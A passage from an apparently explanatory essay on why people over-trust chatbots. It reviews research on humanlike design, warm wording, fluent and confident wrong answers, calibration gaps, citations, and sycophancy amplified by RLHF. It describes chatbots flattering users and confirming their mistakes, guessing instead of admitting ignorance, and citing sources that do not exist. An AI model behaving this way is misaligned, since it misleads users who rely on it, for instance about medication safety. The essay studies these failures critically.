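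Mistaken beliefs about what a chatbot has done, such as whether it checked a source, probably matter more for over-trust than the belief that it is conscious. A person who thinks a chatbot is conscious can still check its answers, since conscious beings can be wrong. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its invented court cases were real could be misled without thinking it was conscious, because he only had to believe its reply that it had looked them up.

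### Do people really believe these things?

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the question and covered ten countries. In the first of its two experiments, 1,100 people chatted for about four minutes with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and its instructions barred it from pretending to be human. Afterwards, almost 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, and 25% rated it machinelike. Most also rated it at least somewhat intelligent (90%), empathetic (78%) and conscious (75%).

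The answers differed by country. On a scale from 1 (completely machinelike) to 5 (completely humanlike), the average was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Men and women gave similar ratings, and so did heavy and light users of AI. About three-quarters of participants wanted future AI to be more humanlike than the chatbot they had just used.

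The figure for consciousness is weaker evidence than it looks, since most people seem to have called the chatbot conscious only because a questionnaire raised the idea. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also asked people to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether it understood their point of view, and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. These percentages are approximate because an AI model sorted the comments, not very accurately, but the gap is too large for sorting errors to explain.

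Peters lists ten attitudes that people might express by saying "this chatbot is conscious", and several involve no belief. A survey respondent may give whatever answer seems expected, an enthusiast may want to show loyalty to other fans of AI, and a user may be playing along, as people do with cartoon characters. A company may hint that its chatbot has feelings to attract customers. Peters's example is Replika, a companion chatbot whose makers advertise it as a friend that "cares" but deny on a help page that it is sentient.

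Other people half-believe that a chatbot is conscious, or treat it as conscious just in case, without judging that it is. Full belief can be reasonable, as when a first-time user has no better explanation for what she sees and changes her mind when she gets one. It can also be biased, and Peters's list extends to two kinds of delusion. Surveys rely on what people report, so it is hard to use them to distinguish users who are playing along from those who believe.

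Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, object to treating close relationships with chatbots as a sign of confusion. They argue that many of the people involved, including many neurodivergent people, know what AI is. Bye and Kuhlmann say that OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026 affected about 800,000 users. Commentators treated the protests as proof of dependency, but Bye and Kuhlmann think the protesters were reacting sensibly to losing something that mattered to them.

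Bye and Kuhlmann are right that behaviour is poor evidence of belief. People cry at films without thinking that the actors have died. But some users do hold mistaken beliefs, and Bye and Kuhlmann accept that systems built to simulate emotion for profit carry real risks of exploitation.

### Do false beliefs about a chatbot undermine autonomy?

In *Undisclosed Conversational AIs*, Marchegiani argues that not knowing you are talking to an AI reduces your autonomy, meaning your ability to act according to your own values. This makes it worse than a harmless mistake, such as thinking that a tomato is a vegetable. The essay offers two tests for whether a false belief reduces autonomy.

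Under the *intention test*, a false belief undermines autonomy if it prevents the person's choice from matching her intention. Someone who boards a train to Cambridge thinking it goes to Oxford fails to do what she meant to. The *materiality test*, which comes from the law on informed consent to medical treatment, is whether a reasonable person in the same position would have taken the truth into account.

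Marchegiani's clearest case is the "hi mum" scam, in which a stranger texts a parent, pretends to be their child with a lost phone, and asks for money. The parent intends to help their child but pays a thief. No reasonable parent would have paid if they had known who was asking, so the false belief meets both tests.

In a more everyday case, Smith reports a spam post through a website's help chat without realising that AI is answering. She is patient and polite to avoid hurting anyone's feelings, and she answers questions about how she uses the site. If she had known, she might have been brisker and shared less. Marchegiani also describes a sales experiment in which a chatbot sold as much as experienced staff when customers took it for a person. Sales fell by 80% when customers knew it was a chatbot. Knowing this clearly mattered to them, but the experiment doesn't show which group chose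 better. Some customers may have turned down a product they would have liked.

Most people who open ChatGPT already know that it is AI, so the argument has to work differently for them. According to Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, Marchegiani also thinks users misapply human norms when they assume that a system understands, cares or reasons. Suppose the woman knows she is using a program, but assumes from its sympathetic tone that it would have warned her if ibuprofen were dangerous, and takes the tablets. Her assumption also meets both tests, because she meant to avoid harm and a reasonable person would want to know that the sympathy was no sign of a safety check.

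If a user's false belief about a chatbot only leads her to type "thank you", it does her almost no harm. Marchegiani's tests apply to a particular belief and a particular decision, so they can't show that human-like chatbots reduce autonomy in general. Whether chatbots do so for people who know they are using AI depends on how often those people hold such beliefs and act on them.

### Can a false belief be innocent?

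Peters argues that some people who wrongly believe that a chatbot has a mind deserve no blame for it. The argument uses the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's concept of *epistemic innocence*. An irrational belief is epistemically innocent if it brings the believer a significant epistemic benefit, such as help in gaining or keeping knowledge, that she could not get from any less irrational belief available to her.

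Peters applies this to four kinds of user. One knows little about computers and still believes a chatbot is conscious after an expert has denied it. The idea that a mindless machine wrote the chatbot's fluent replies makes no sense to her. Her belief explains them and gives her the confidence to explore further. Another user is lonely, ill or bereaved. Feeling understood may encourage this person to keep talking about their life and so remember it, and giving up the belief could be unbearable. Peters thinks both users' beliefs can be innocent, but warns that the harms of a delusion may vastly outweigh its benefits.

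The other two have no such excuse. Someone who uses the chatbot for entertainment could easily accept that it has no feelings, but finds that less fun to believe. An engineer knows the evidence but ignores it, perhaps because believing that the chatbot has feelings is good for business.

None of this refutes Marchegiani, because a user can be blameless for a false belief and still lose autonomy if it leads her to choices that don't achieve what she wants. A parent who falls for the "hi mum" scam has done nothing wrong but has still lost the money. Peters's argument also shifts some of the responsibility to companies, because the more human they make a chatbot seem, the harder it is for users to reach the truth.

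People should be corrected with care, at least where a mistaken belief supports someone who has little else. The case for leaving an inexperienced user's belief uncorrected is less convincing. Thinking of a chatbot as a human mind may give her the confidence to use it, but it also leads her to expect the wrong things, such as that the chatbot will hesitate when it is unsure. It would be better for her to think of it as a program that has learned from a great deal of writing and sometimes gets things wrong, which she can understand without knowing any statistics.

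### Can a design deceive people if nobody means it to?

Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023) argues that a system is deceptive if it can systematically induce false beliefs in its users. Under this definition, deception doesn't require an intention to mislead, as a lie does, so a chatbot can be deceptive even if it has no intentions and its developers only wanted a pleasant product. Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* compares chatbots with "dark patterns", the tricks some websites use to steer visitors, but locates the deception in the human-like replies instead of in hidden buttons or menus.

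Public Citizen's definition is too broad. A straight stick looks bent in water, which also systematically produces false beliefs, but nobody would call the water deceptive. Biological mimicry is a better model. A hoverfly's yellow and black stripes lead birds to mistake it for a wasp. Nobody intended this, but the stripes count as deceptive because they have persisted as a result of the birds' mistake.

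A chatbot's manner could be deceptive in the same way. Suppose a company tests two versions and keeps the one people return to more often, and they return because they think it cares about them. That false belief explains why the company kept the version, even if no employee wanted users to hold it. By this standard, a pause before a reply is deceptive if it survives because it makes users think somebody is typing, but not if the computer needs the time to work. Intention still matters for blame, and a company that discovers what its users believe and changes nothing is harder to excuse than one that never knew.

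### Does a chatbot that seems human get more trust?

In their second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues changed how human the chatbot seemed and measured what happened to trust. They recruited 400 people in each of six countries and gave them one of four versions of the same GPT-4o chatbot, all of which they knew to be AI. The versions combined two changes:

- **Design characteristics.** The human-like design had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language, and replies that varied in length and speed. The machine-like design had a robot emoji and quick, even, neutral replies.
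- **Conversational sociability.** The sociable chatbot was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other kept to facts and the task.

On the five-point scale, people rated the version with both human-like features 0.39 points more human-like than the version with neither. Each feature alone added about 0.2 points. The features, alone or together, did not change how intelligent, competent or conscious the chatbot seemed to people.

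The researchers measured trust with a game. Each participant had 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to the AI. The points sent were tripled, and the AI then decided how many to give back. People sent practically the same amount to the most and the least human-like versions, and the experiment was large enough to rule out all but a small difference. People across the six countries also did not report significantly more trust in the questionnaire. However, they sent more messages to the human-like version. A human-like manner might therefore expose people to more wrong answers by keeping them talking, even if it doesn't make them more likely to believe each answer.

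The results varied by country. Users in Brazil, Germany and the United States found the version with both features clearly more human-like, but users in Egypt, India and Japan did not. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the effect as reliable in every country. In Brazil, human-like features made people engage more, report more trust in the chatbot, and feel more inclined to see it as a friend. In Japan, people who used the version with a human-like design but no added warmth reported less trust and were less keen to use it again.

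These national differences need to be replicated before anyone bases a policy on them. About 100 people per country used each version, too few to detect small effects. The researchers also compared three versions with the plainest one on six measures in six countries, a total of 108 comparisons. About five of those would look significant by chance alone. The researchers describe this part of the work as exploratory.

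The trust game is also an imperfect measure of over-trust. Participants learned that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, so the game mainly measured whether they expected it to share. A person might expect a chatbot to keep its points but still believe its advice about ibuprofen. The conversations were short, typed and about harmless subjects, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that spoken conversation or medical questions might produce different results.

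### Names, photographs, voices and tone

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot was called either David or a bot number, had either a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, and wrote either like a friendly person or like a machine. Writing style had the largest effect on how human it seemed, adding 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photograph added 0.20, which was borderline, and the name added almost nothing.

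None of these cues clearly changed trust, but people who found the adviser more human trusted it more. The correlation was 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for trust based on feeling. Both results can hold if the cues changed perceived human-likeness too little to have a detectable effect on trust. The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by about 0.18 standard deviations. Even if the correlations were entirely causal, that would raise trust in competence by only about 0.07 standard deviations (0.18 × 0.39) and trust based on feeling by about 0.11 (0.18 × 0.59). An experiment of this size would miss effects that small more often than it found them.

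The correlations may not be causal. A person who already likes chatbots may rate them as both more human and more trustworthy. Reani and colleagues' findings on risk are also less alarming than their abstract. Overall, people who found the adviser more human saw slightly more risk in its recommendation. The abstract reports that human-likeness lowers perceived risk indirectly by increasing trust, and people who trusted the adviser's competence more did see less risk.

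Other studies did find effects on trust. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) covers more than 2,000 interactions with 115 people, in which a warmer chatbot seemed both more human and more trustworthy. A more competent one gained trust without seeming more human, so trust doesn't have to depend on human-likeness. On voice, Reani and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cohn and others that varied a language model's wording and the medium of its answers. People who found the system more human also thought its information more accurate and worried less about the consequences of errors.

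Ferrario and colleagues summarise a 2025 analysis by Klein that combined many experiments on text chatbots. On average, human-like cues had a small positive effect on people's social responses, a broad category that includes trust, but its size varied with the type of cue and the task. Ferrario and colleagues also cite cases in which such cues backfired, for example by increasing people's anger or frustrating experienced users.

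The kind of trust that the cues produce also matters. Mao and colleagues showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant inside a Reddit page and measured separately how able, principled and well-meaning people thought it was. When the researchers allowed for how intelligent the assistant seemed, people who saw it as more like a person also thought it more well-meaning, but not reliably more able or principled. This is a correlation too, but it suggests why the woman with back pain might be misled. She may not overestimate the chatbot's medical knowledge, but still assume that something that seems so concerned about her would have mentioned any danger.

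### Do people accept more wrong answers from a warm chatbot?

*The Decision to Verify* comes closest to testing this. Its 199 participants answered six hard factual questions, such as which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A GPT-4.1 chatbot suggested an answer to each, and three of the six were wrong. Roughly half of the participants had a neutral chatbot. The others saw the same answers in warmer language, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

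People who used the warm chatbot had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. On this estimate, a person who would have accepted half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about two-thirds of the warm one's. The data are compatible with anything from a trivial increase to roughly four times the odds.

The paper emphasises that warmth had a statistically significant effect only on agreement with wrong answers (p = 0.030). But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly the same size and just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that warmth made people agree more in general. That would raise over-reliance, lower under-reliance, and leave people no better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

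Warmth did not clearly change whether people checked the answers or how many questions they got right. Checking depended mostly on the person. For all six questions, 82 people visited ordinary websites, while 63 did so for none. People could agree with more of the chatbot's wrong answers without clearly scoring worse because each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could easily pick another wrong one. Warmth seems to have affected people after they had finished looking, when they had to decide what to believe. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's manner when they explained how they had decided whether to trust it, and four of those held it against the chatbot.

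The difference between the two chatbots was modest, as people rated even the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the other 5.7. The chatbots differed only in wording, but training a model to be warm could also change the content of its answers, which is a separate problem.

The experiments tested different steps on the path from a human-like manner to a false belief about the world. A dash marks a step that an experiment did not test.

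| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Did it seem more human? | Did people trust it more? | Did they accept more wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Design and sociability | Yes | Not overall | – |
| Reani and colleagues | Name, photograph and style | Yes for style, barely for the photograph, no for the name | Not clearly | – |
| *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* | Warmth, empathy and competence | Yes for warmth, no for competence | Yes for both | – |
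| *The Decision to Verify* | Warm wording | – | – | Yes |

None of these studies followed the same people through all four steps, and *The Decision to Verify* did not measure what participants believed about the chatbot. Participants may have agreed with it because they thought it cared, or because a compliment put them in a good mood. If the compliment was enough, a warm manner can mislead people who have no false beliefs about chatbots, and reminding them that they are talking to a program would not protect them.

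## Why do wrong answers sound convincing?

Wrong answers from chatbots sound convincing because they are usually as polished, confident and detailed as right ones. When people talk to each other, these qualities are some evidence that the speaker knows the answer. A pharmacist who isn't sure whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin will probably hesitate or look it up, and the customer can see that. A chatbot can give a wrong answer without showing any such sign of doubt.

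### How people decide what to believe

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people constantly check what others tell them, mostly without noticing. *Epistemic vigilance* is their term for these mental checks on the speaker and on what the speaker says. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but still watch where everyone is going, and pay more attention if somebody looks aggressive or distracted.

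A good source has to be competent and willing to share what she knows honestly. An expert on Japanese prints may be an excellent guide to them, but less so when she is selling one. Even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before and who seem kind, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest person will say something false. Adults consider motives too. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites evidence that people find scientific research less credible when they learn that it had private funding.

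People check what they are told against what they already believe, but only against the few beliefs that come to mind as they work out what the speaker means. If Lucy says that Gil is 22, a listener who thought Gil was a doctor will notice a problem, because medical training takes years. The woman with back pain has no beliefs about ibuprofen and warfarin that a wrong answer could contradict, so she has to judge the answer mainly by whether its source seems competent and honest.

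Some psychologists think people believe first and check later. In an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and others, participants read statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then saw whether each was true or false. If the researchers distracted them at that moment, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer accepted them automatically. This fits the finding that people followed fewer of a chatbot's wrong answers when they had money at stake and got feedback.

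### Signals that cost a chatbot nothing

*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) suggests that chatbots may get past these checks without deceiving anyone. As Magnus argued, a chatbot can pick up an expert's style without the knowledge behind it. Maynard makes a similar point about other signs of a good source, such as attention to somebody else's problem, which takes a person time and effort but a chatbot almost none. Maynard calls such features *honest non-signals*. They are honest because the text really is fluent and helpful, and non-signals because those qualities reveal little about whether the text is true.

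People have learned to ignore other signals that take little effort to produce, such as an advertiser's claim that a product is the best. Maynard thinks people don't ignore chatbots in the same way because their text looks as if it took effort, responds to the user's own question and comes from something with no obvious stake in being believed. The company behind the chatbot may have a stake, but it is harder to see than a salesman's commission.

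If better models also write better, fluency may still help people choose between chatbots. But it can't help them find one chatbot's mistakes if those are as fluent as everything else it writes.

Maynard acknowledges that nobody has tested the hypothesis directly. A good test would show people the same right and wrong answers in polished or clumsy wording, and attribute them to a person or a chatbot. If Maynard is right, people should accept more wrong answers when the wording is polished, and be more careful when the text sounds hesitant. Maynard expects weaker effects when people know the subject, compare sources, face high stakes or get clear feedback about errors.

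Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, because they use chatbots more and are confident that they would notice a problem. In experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Jones and colleagues, people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to mislead, so the simplest version of this idea looks doubtful. But those experiments were short, so they don't show what years of heavy use would do.

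### Does fluent text feel true?

Psychologists have good evidence that people are more likely to believe statements that are easy to process. Maynard cites an experiment by Fazio and others in which this happened even when people had knowledge that contradicted the statement. In another, by Nadarevic and Aßfalg, the effect persisted despite an explicit warning. Researchers in this field often make statements easier to process by repeating them rather than by writing them well, so the results may not fully apply to chatbots.

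The evidence on AI text is more limited. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to judge true and fabricated passages. Without an added cue, people gave the fabrications an average rating of 6.28 and the true passages 5.78, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues call this a "fluency trap", but comparing true and false text can't show that fluency was the cause, since people may have lacked the knowledge to tell them apart.

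*Lost Before Translation* (2026) tests this more directly, because its readers compared versions of the same text. After a chain of about a hundred AI rewrites, readers rated a text about artificial sweeteners 0.5 to 1.0 points more credible on a seven-point scale, whether the original was cautious or assertive. But they did not become more inclined to use sweeteners. Repeated rewriting can also change a text's content, so fluency may not explain the whole increase in credibility.

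Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, concludes that researchers still need to test whether AI's false statements persuade people through their fluency and authoritative tone. That seems fair for fluency, but researchers have tested length and expressed certainty more directly.

### The calibration gap

A language model can contain useful information about its own reliability that chatbots don't normally show to users. When the model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability, and a low probability for the chosen option suggests that the answer may be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with the judgments of 301 people who saw only the model's words. Each person read answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

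The *calibration gap* is the difference between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence, judged by how well each matches the model's accuracy. To measure the match, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, N is the total number of answers, and the last part is the difference between the group's average confidence and the share of its answers that were right. A score of zero is perfect. Suppose a model gets 22 of 40 questions right.

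| Whose confidence | Answers in group | Average confidence | Share right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's | 30 | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| The user's | 10 | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| The model's | 20 | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| The model's | 20 | 40% | 35% | 5 points |

The user's calibration error is 25 points (three-quarters of 30 plus a quarter of 10). The model's is 5 points, so the calibration gap is 20 points.

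Steyvers and colleagues found a gap between the probability a model assigned to its answer and people's confidence in that answer for all three models they tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o). On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by being too confident. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model's probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People's confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

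These models are old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low. The models got only 50% to 63% of the selected questions right, so a person who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. This doesn't explain why people's judgments were a much poorer guide to the model's mistakes than its own probabilities were.

### Sure wording and long explanations

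In a second set of experiments, with 179 of the 301 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied how confident the answers sounded and how long they were. Some began "I am sure", some "I am somewhat sure" and some "I am not sure". Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The remaining answers had no explanation, only the answer and the model's confidence level.

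People believed confidently worded answers most and uncertainly worded ones least, so they do notice expressions of doubt. Their vigilance seems to work when the text contains cues they can detect. Matching the wording to the model's probability also narrowed the calibration gap, which matters for designing remedies.

Longer explanations also raised confidence, but they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, people rated the right one higher 54% of the time with long explanations, compared with 57% with no explanation. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned sure and unsure wording without regard to whether the answer was right. They did this at every length, so the comparison between lengths is still fair.

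A long explanation should help a reader who can check its steps. Most participants couldn't check them, because few had expert knowledge of the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Given what they knew, following the model was sensible, even though they were too confident in it.

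### Confidence that outlasts the AI

A source's confidence can also affect how sure people are of their own judgment. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people guess whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from personal details such as age and occupation. Each participant made 40 guesses alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone, and rated their confidence each time. The AI was right 80% of the time and showed an average confidence of 80.4%.

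While people worked with the AI, their average confidence in their own guesses moved about 0.4 standard deviations closer to the AI's confidence, even though they recorded each guess before seeing the AI's. Most of this change remained in the last 40 guesses, which they made without the AI. Their accuracy didn't improve. It averaged about 64% without AI help, so anyone whose confidence rose to 80% had become overconfident. A person who began at 95% would have become better calibrated by moving towards the AI's confidence.

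Feedback weakened the effect. Among people who learned after each guess whether they had been right, the change that persisted without the AI was no longer statistically clear. Everyone in the experiment worked with the same AI, so there was no comparison group to show how much confidence changes with practice alone. The AI was also an income predictor that displayed percentages, and people might respond differently to a chatbot that says "definitely".

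*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes related experiments by Fernandes and others in which people used a language model to solve logic problems from a law school admission test. In one, 246 people scored about three points above a standard benchmark but overestimated their scores by about four points. In the film experiments, access to an AI also raised people's confidence, even though the AI was nearly always wrong.

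### Do citations make an answer look checked?

A chatbot usually gives one finished answer, and a few citations beneath it suggest that somebody has read the sources and settled the matter. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this by showing people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even when these were random.

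Ding and colleagues found that people who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, especially if they found a link that had nothing to do with the answer, but people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check. The study measured reported trust, so it doesn't show how many more wrong answers people would accept. The result is still worrying because few people open the links in AI search summaries.

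Even a real source may not support an answer. Shao gives the example of Google's AI Overview, which cited an April Fools' article about microscopic bees that power computers and presented the story as fact. A reader who saw only the link had no reason to suspect a joke.

Chatbots sometimes cite sources that don't exist. In 2023, Heersmink and colleagues asked Google's chatbot Bard for an essay with references on the philosophical idea that the mind extends into the tools people use. Bard cited a book by "J. Sutton" and "P. Levy". John Sutton and Neil Levy have both written about that idea, but never a book together. The familiar surnames made the fake citation more believable to anyone who knew the field slightly.

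Adding more sources doesn't reliably solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues had a model answer 200 questions and searched the web for support for each claim. The amount of support they found was no better than chance at separating true answers from false ones. Many web pages can support a popular misconception. The study used one automated scoring method with an older model, and a person who read the pages instead of just counting links might do better.

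### Why models guess

Wrong answers sound convincing partly because of how developers score models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives no marks for a blank. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One admits that it doesn't know the rest and scores 70. The other guesses, gets six more right and scores 76, even though it also gives 24 wrong answers.

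| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score if each error costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that admits ignorance | 70 | 0 | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| Model that guesses | 76 | 24 | 0 | 76 | 52 |

The guessing model scores higher under the usual rules, although it makes 24 false statements. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above k / (1 + k). With no penalty, any chance above zero is enough. The chance must be above 50% with a one-point penalty and above 75% with a three-point penalty.

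*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. It also describes a problem with training models on people's ratings of answers. Raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a model trained on their ratings learns to sound sure.

Wrong answers also come from the first stage of training, when a model learns to write by predicting text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern that would separate the true date from a false one. Kalai and colleagues argue that some errors are therefore statistically inevitable at that stage. They think later training and testing preserve these errors by rewarding guesses, and they want the developers of the main tests to change the scoring.

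### How often do models admit that they don't know?

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five models that anyone can download, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They asked 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one missing an essential detail. "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The best reply to the second is to ask which chief. The woman with back pain asks a similar question if she types "Can I take ibuprofen?" without mentioning warfarin.

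The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, they mentioned an assumption or the missing information only 5.7% of the time and otherwise answered as if the question were complete. Of the answers they attempted, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions.

Across both forms, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), so a hedge is a good reason to check an answer, but the lack of one is poor reassurance. Wrong answers were not clearly more likely to contain a hedge when the question was incomplete.

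These rates come from hard questions and don't apply to everyday use. Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging, and they limited or turned off the models' reasoning. Gemma 4 gave 60.8% of its wrong answers without a hedge, compared with 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The study didn't include the leading commercial models, which may be better at flagging questions they can't answer.

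### When a tool stops being noticed

Even a user who knows all this may forget it while the conversation is going well. Heersmink and colleagues explain why with an idea from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. An experienced carpenter thinks about the nail and hardly notices the hammer, which has become *transparent in use*. A computer mouse is transparent in the same way until its battery runs out and the user has to think about the mouse itself.

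A chatbot can become transparent in this way because typing a question takes no special skill and the answers are easy to read. The user thinks about her back and the tablets, and stops thinking about the program that produced the advice. Heersmink and colleagues argue that this smooth interaction can lead people to trust the answers too much, because they no longer ask whether the chatbot is reliable. Their argument is philosophical, and they don't test it with an experiment.

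A strange answer can break the flow, but only if the user recognises it as strange. In March 2023, ChatGPT told one of the researchers that Leonardo da Vinci had painted the *Mona Lisa* in 1815. A user who knows that Leonardo died in 1519 will stop and wonder what else the chatbot has got wrong, while one who doesn't will carry on.

This makes a chatbot's failures harder to notice than a hammer's. If the woman with back pain got a wrong answer about ibuprofen, the conversation would go just as smoothly as if the answer were right.

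## What happens when a chatbot keeps agreeing with its user?

People become surer that they are right after talking to a chatbot that agrees with them, even when its agreement is no evidence that they are. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It differs from warmth, since a curt chatbot can still confirm every mistake a user makes. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts as sycophancy only cases where the chatbot should have corrected, qualified or resisted what the user wrote.

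### What are five agreements worth?

Suppose the woman who takes warfarin thinks there is a 20% chance that a single ibuprofen tablet would be harmless, which is odds of 1 to 4. She suggests this to a chatbot, and it agrees. The rule for updating her odds is

new odds = old odds × P(agrees | true) / P(agrees | false)

A user assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one, so when it agrees with her idea, she doubles her odds that the idea is true. She then rephrases the idea four times, and the chatbot agrees each time.

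| Agreements so far | Her odds | Her belief that the tablet is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

Five agreements have multiplied her odds by 32, because she assumes that each one doubles them. That assumption may be wrong. If the chatbot would agree whether or not the tablet was harmless, its agreement should leave the odds unchanged, and her belief should still be 20%.

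A real chatbot probably falls in between. If it agrees with 90% of true ideas and 80% of false ones, five agreements should raise her belief only to 31%. A single disagreement would be better evidence, because the chatbot disagrees with false ideas twice as often as with true ones. That disagreement would halve her original odds, lowering her belief to 11%.

The calculation also treats the five replies as separate pieces of evidence, but even an honest chatbot tends to repeat its own mistakes.

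### How training rewards agreement

The usual name for training on people's ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a model more sycophantic. The developer first uses people's choices between pairs of answers to build a formula that gives every answer a score, called a reward. The developer then trains the model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer y to question x with probability

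π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(β × r(x, y))

Here π₀ is the original model's probability of giving that answer, r is the reward, and β is how strongly training favours high rewards.

Suppose a user believes something false. The original model agrees with her 30% of the time and corrects her 70% of the time. Raters shown one answer of each kind choose the agreeable one 60% of the time, 1.5 times as often as the correction. If the rewards match this preference exactly, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β.

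| Training strength β | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Share of replies that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 49% |
| 4 | 5.06 | 68% |

With β at 4, the model agrees more often than the raters chose agreement. The same training would make the model less sycophantic if raters preferred corrections. It would change little if the original model almost never agreed with the false belief, because there would be few agreeable answers to make more common. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement.

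Whether raters prefer agreement depends on who they are and what they are rating. In work done at Meta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an AI grader to score how agreeable the answers were in three large datasets of people's choices between pairs of answers. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer in about 59% of pairs in two of the datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference appeared where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right. The researchers think this weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them.

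When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, still preferred the agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. Raters from five countries, in a project designed to collect diverse values, slightly preferred the less agreeable one. A small average preference for agreement isn't very reassuring, because training can amplify it. A model rewarded for agreeing with many true claims may also learn to agree with false ones.

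AI raters can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose scoring rules emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. This model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than one trained with rules that downplayed those values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

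### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

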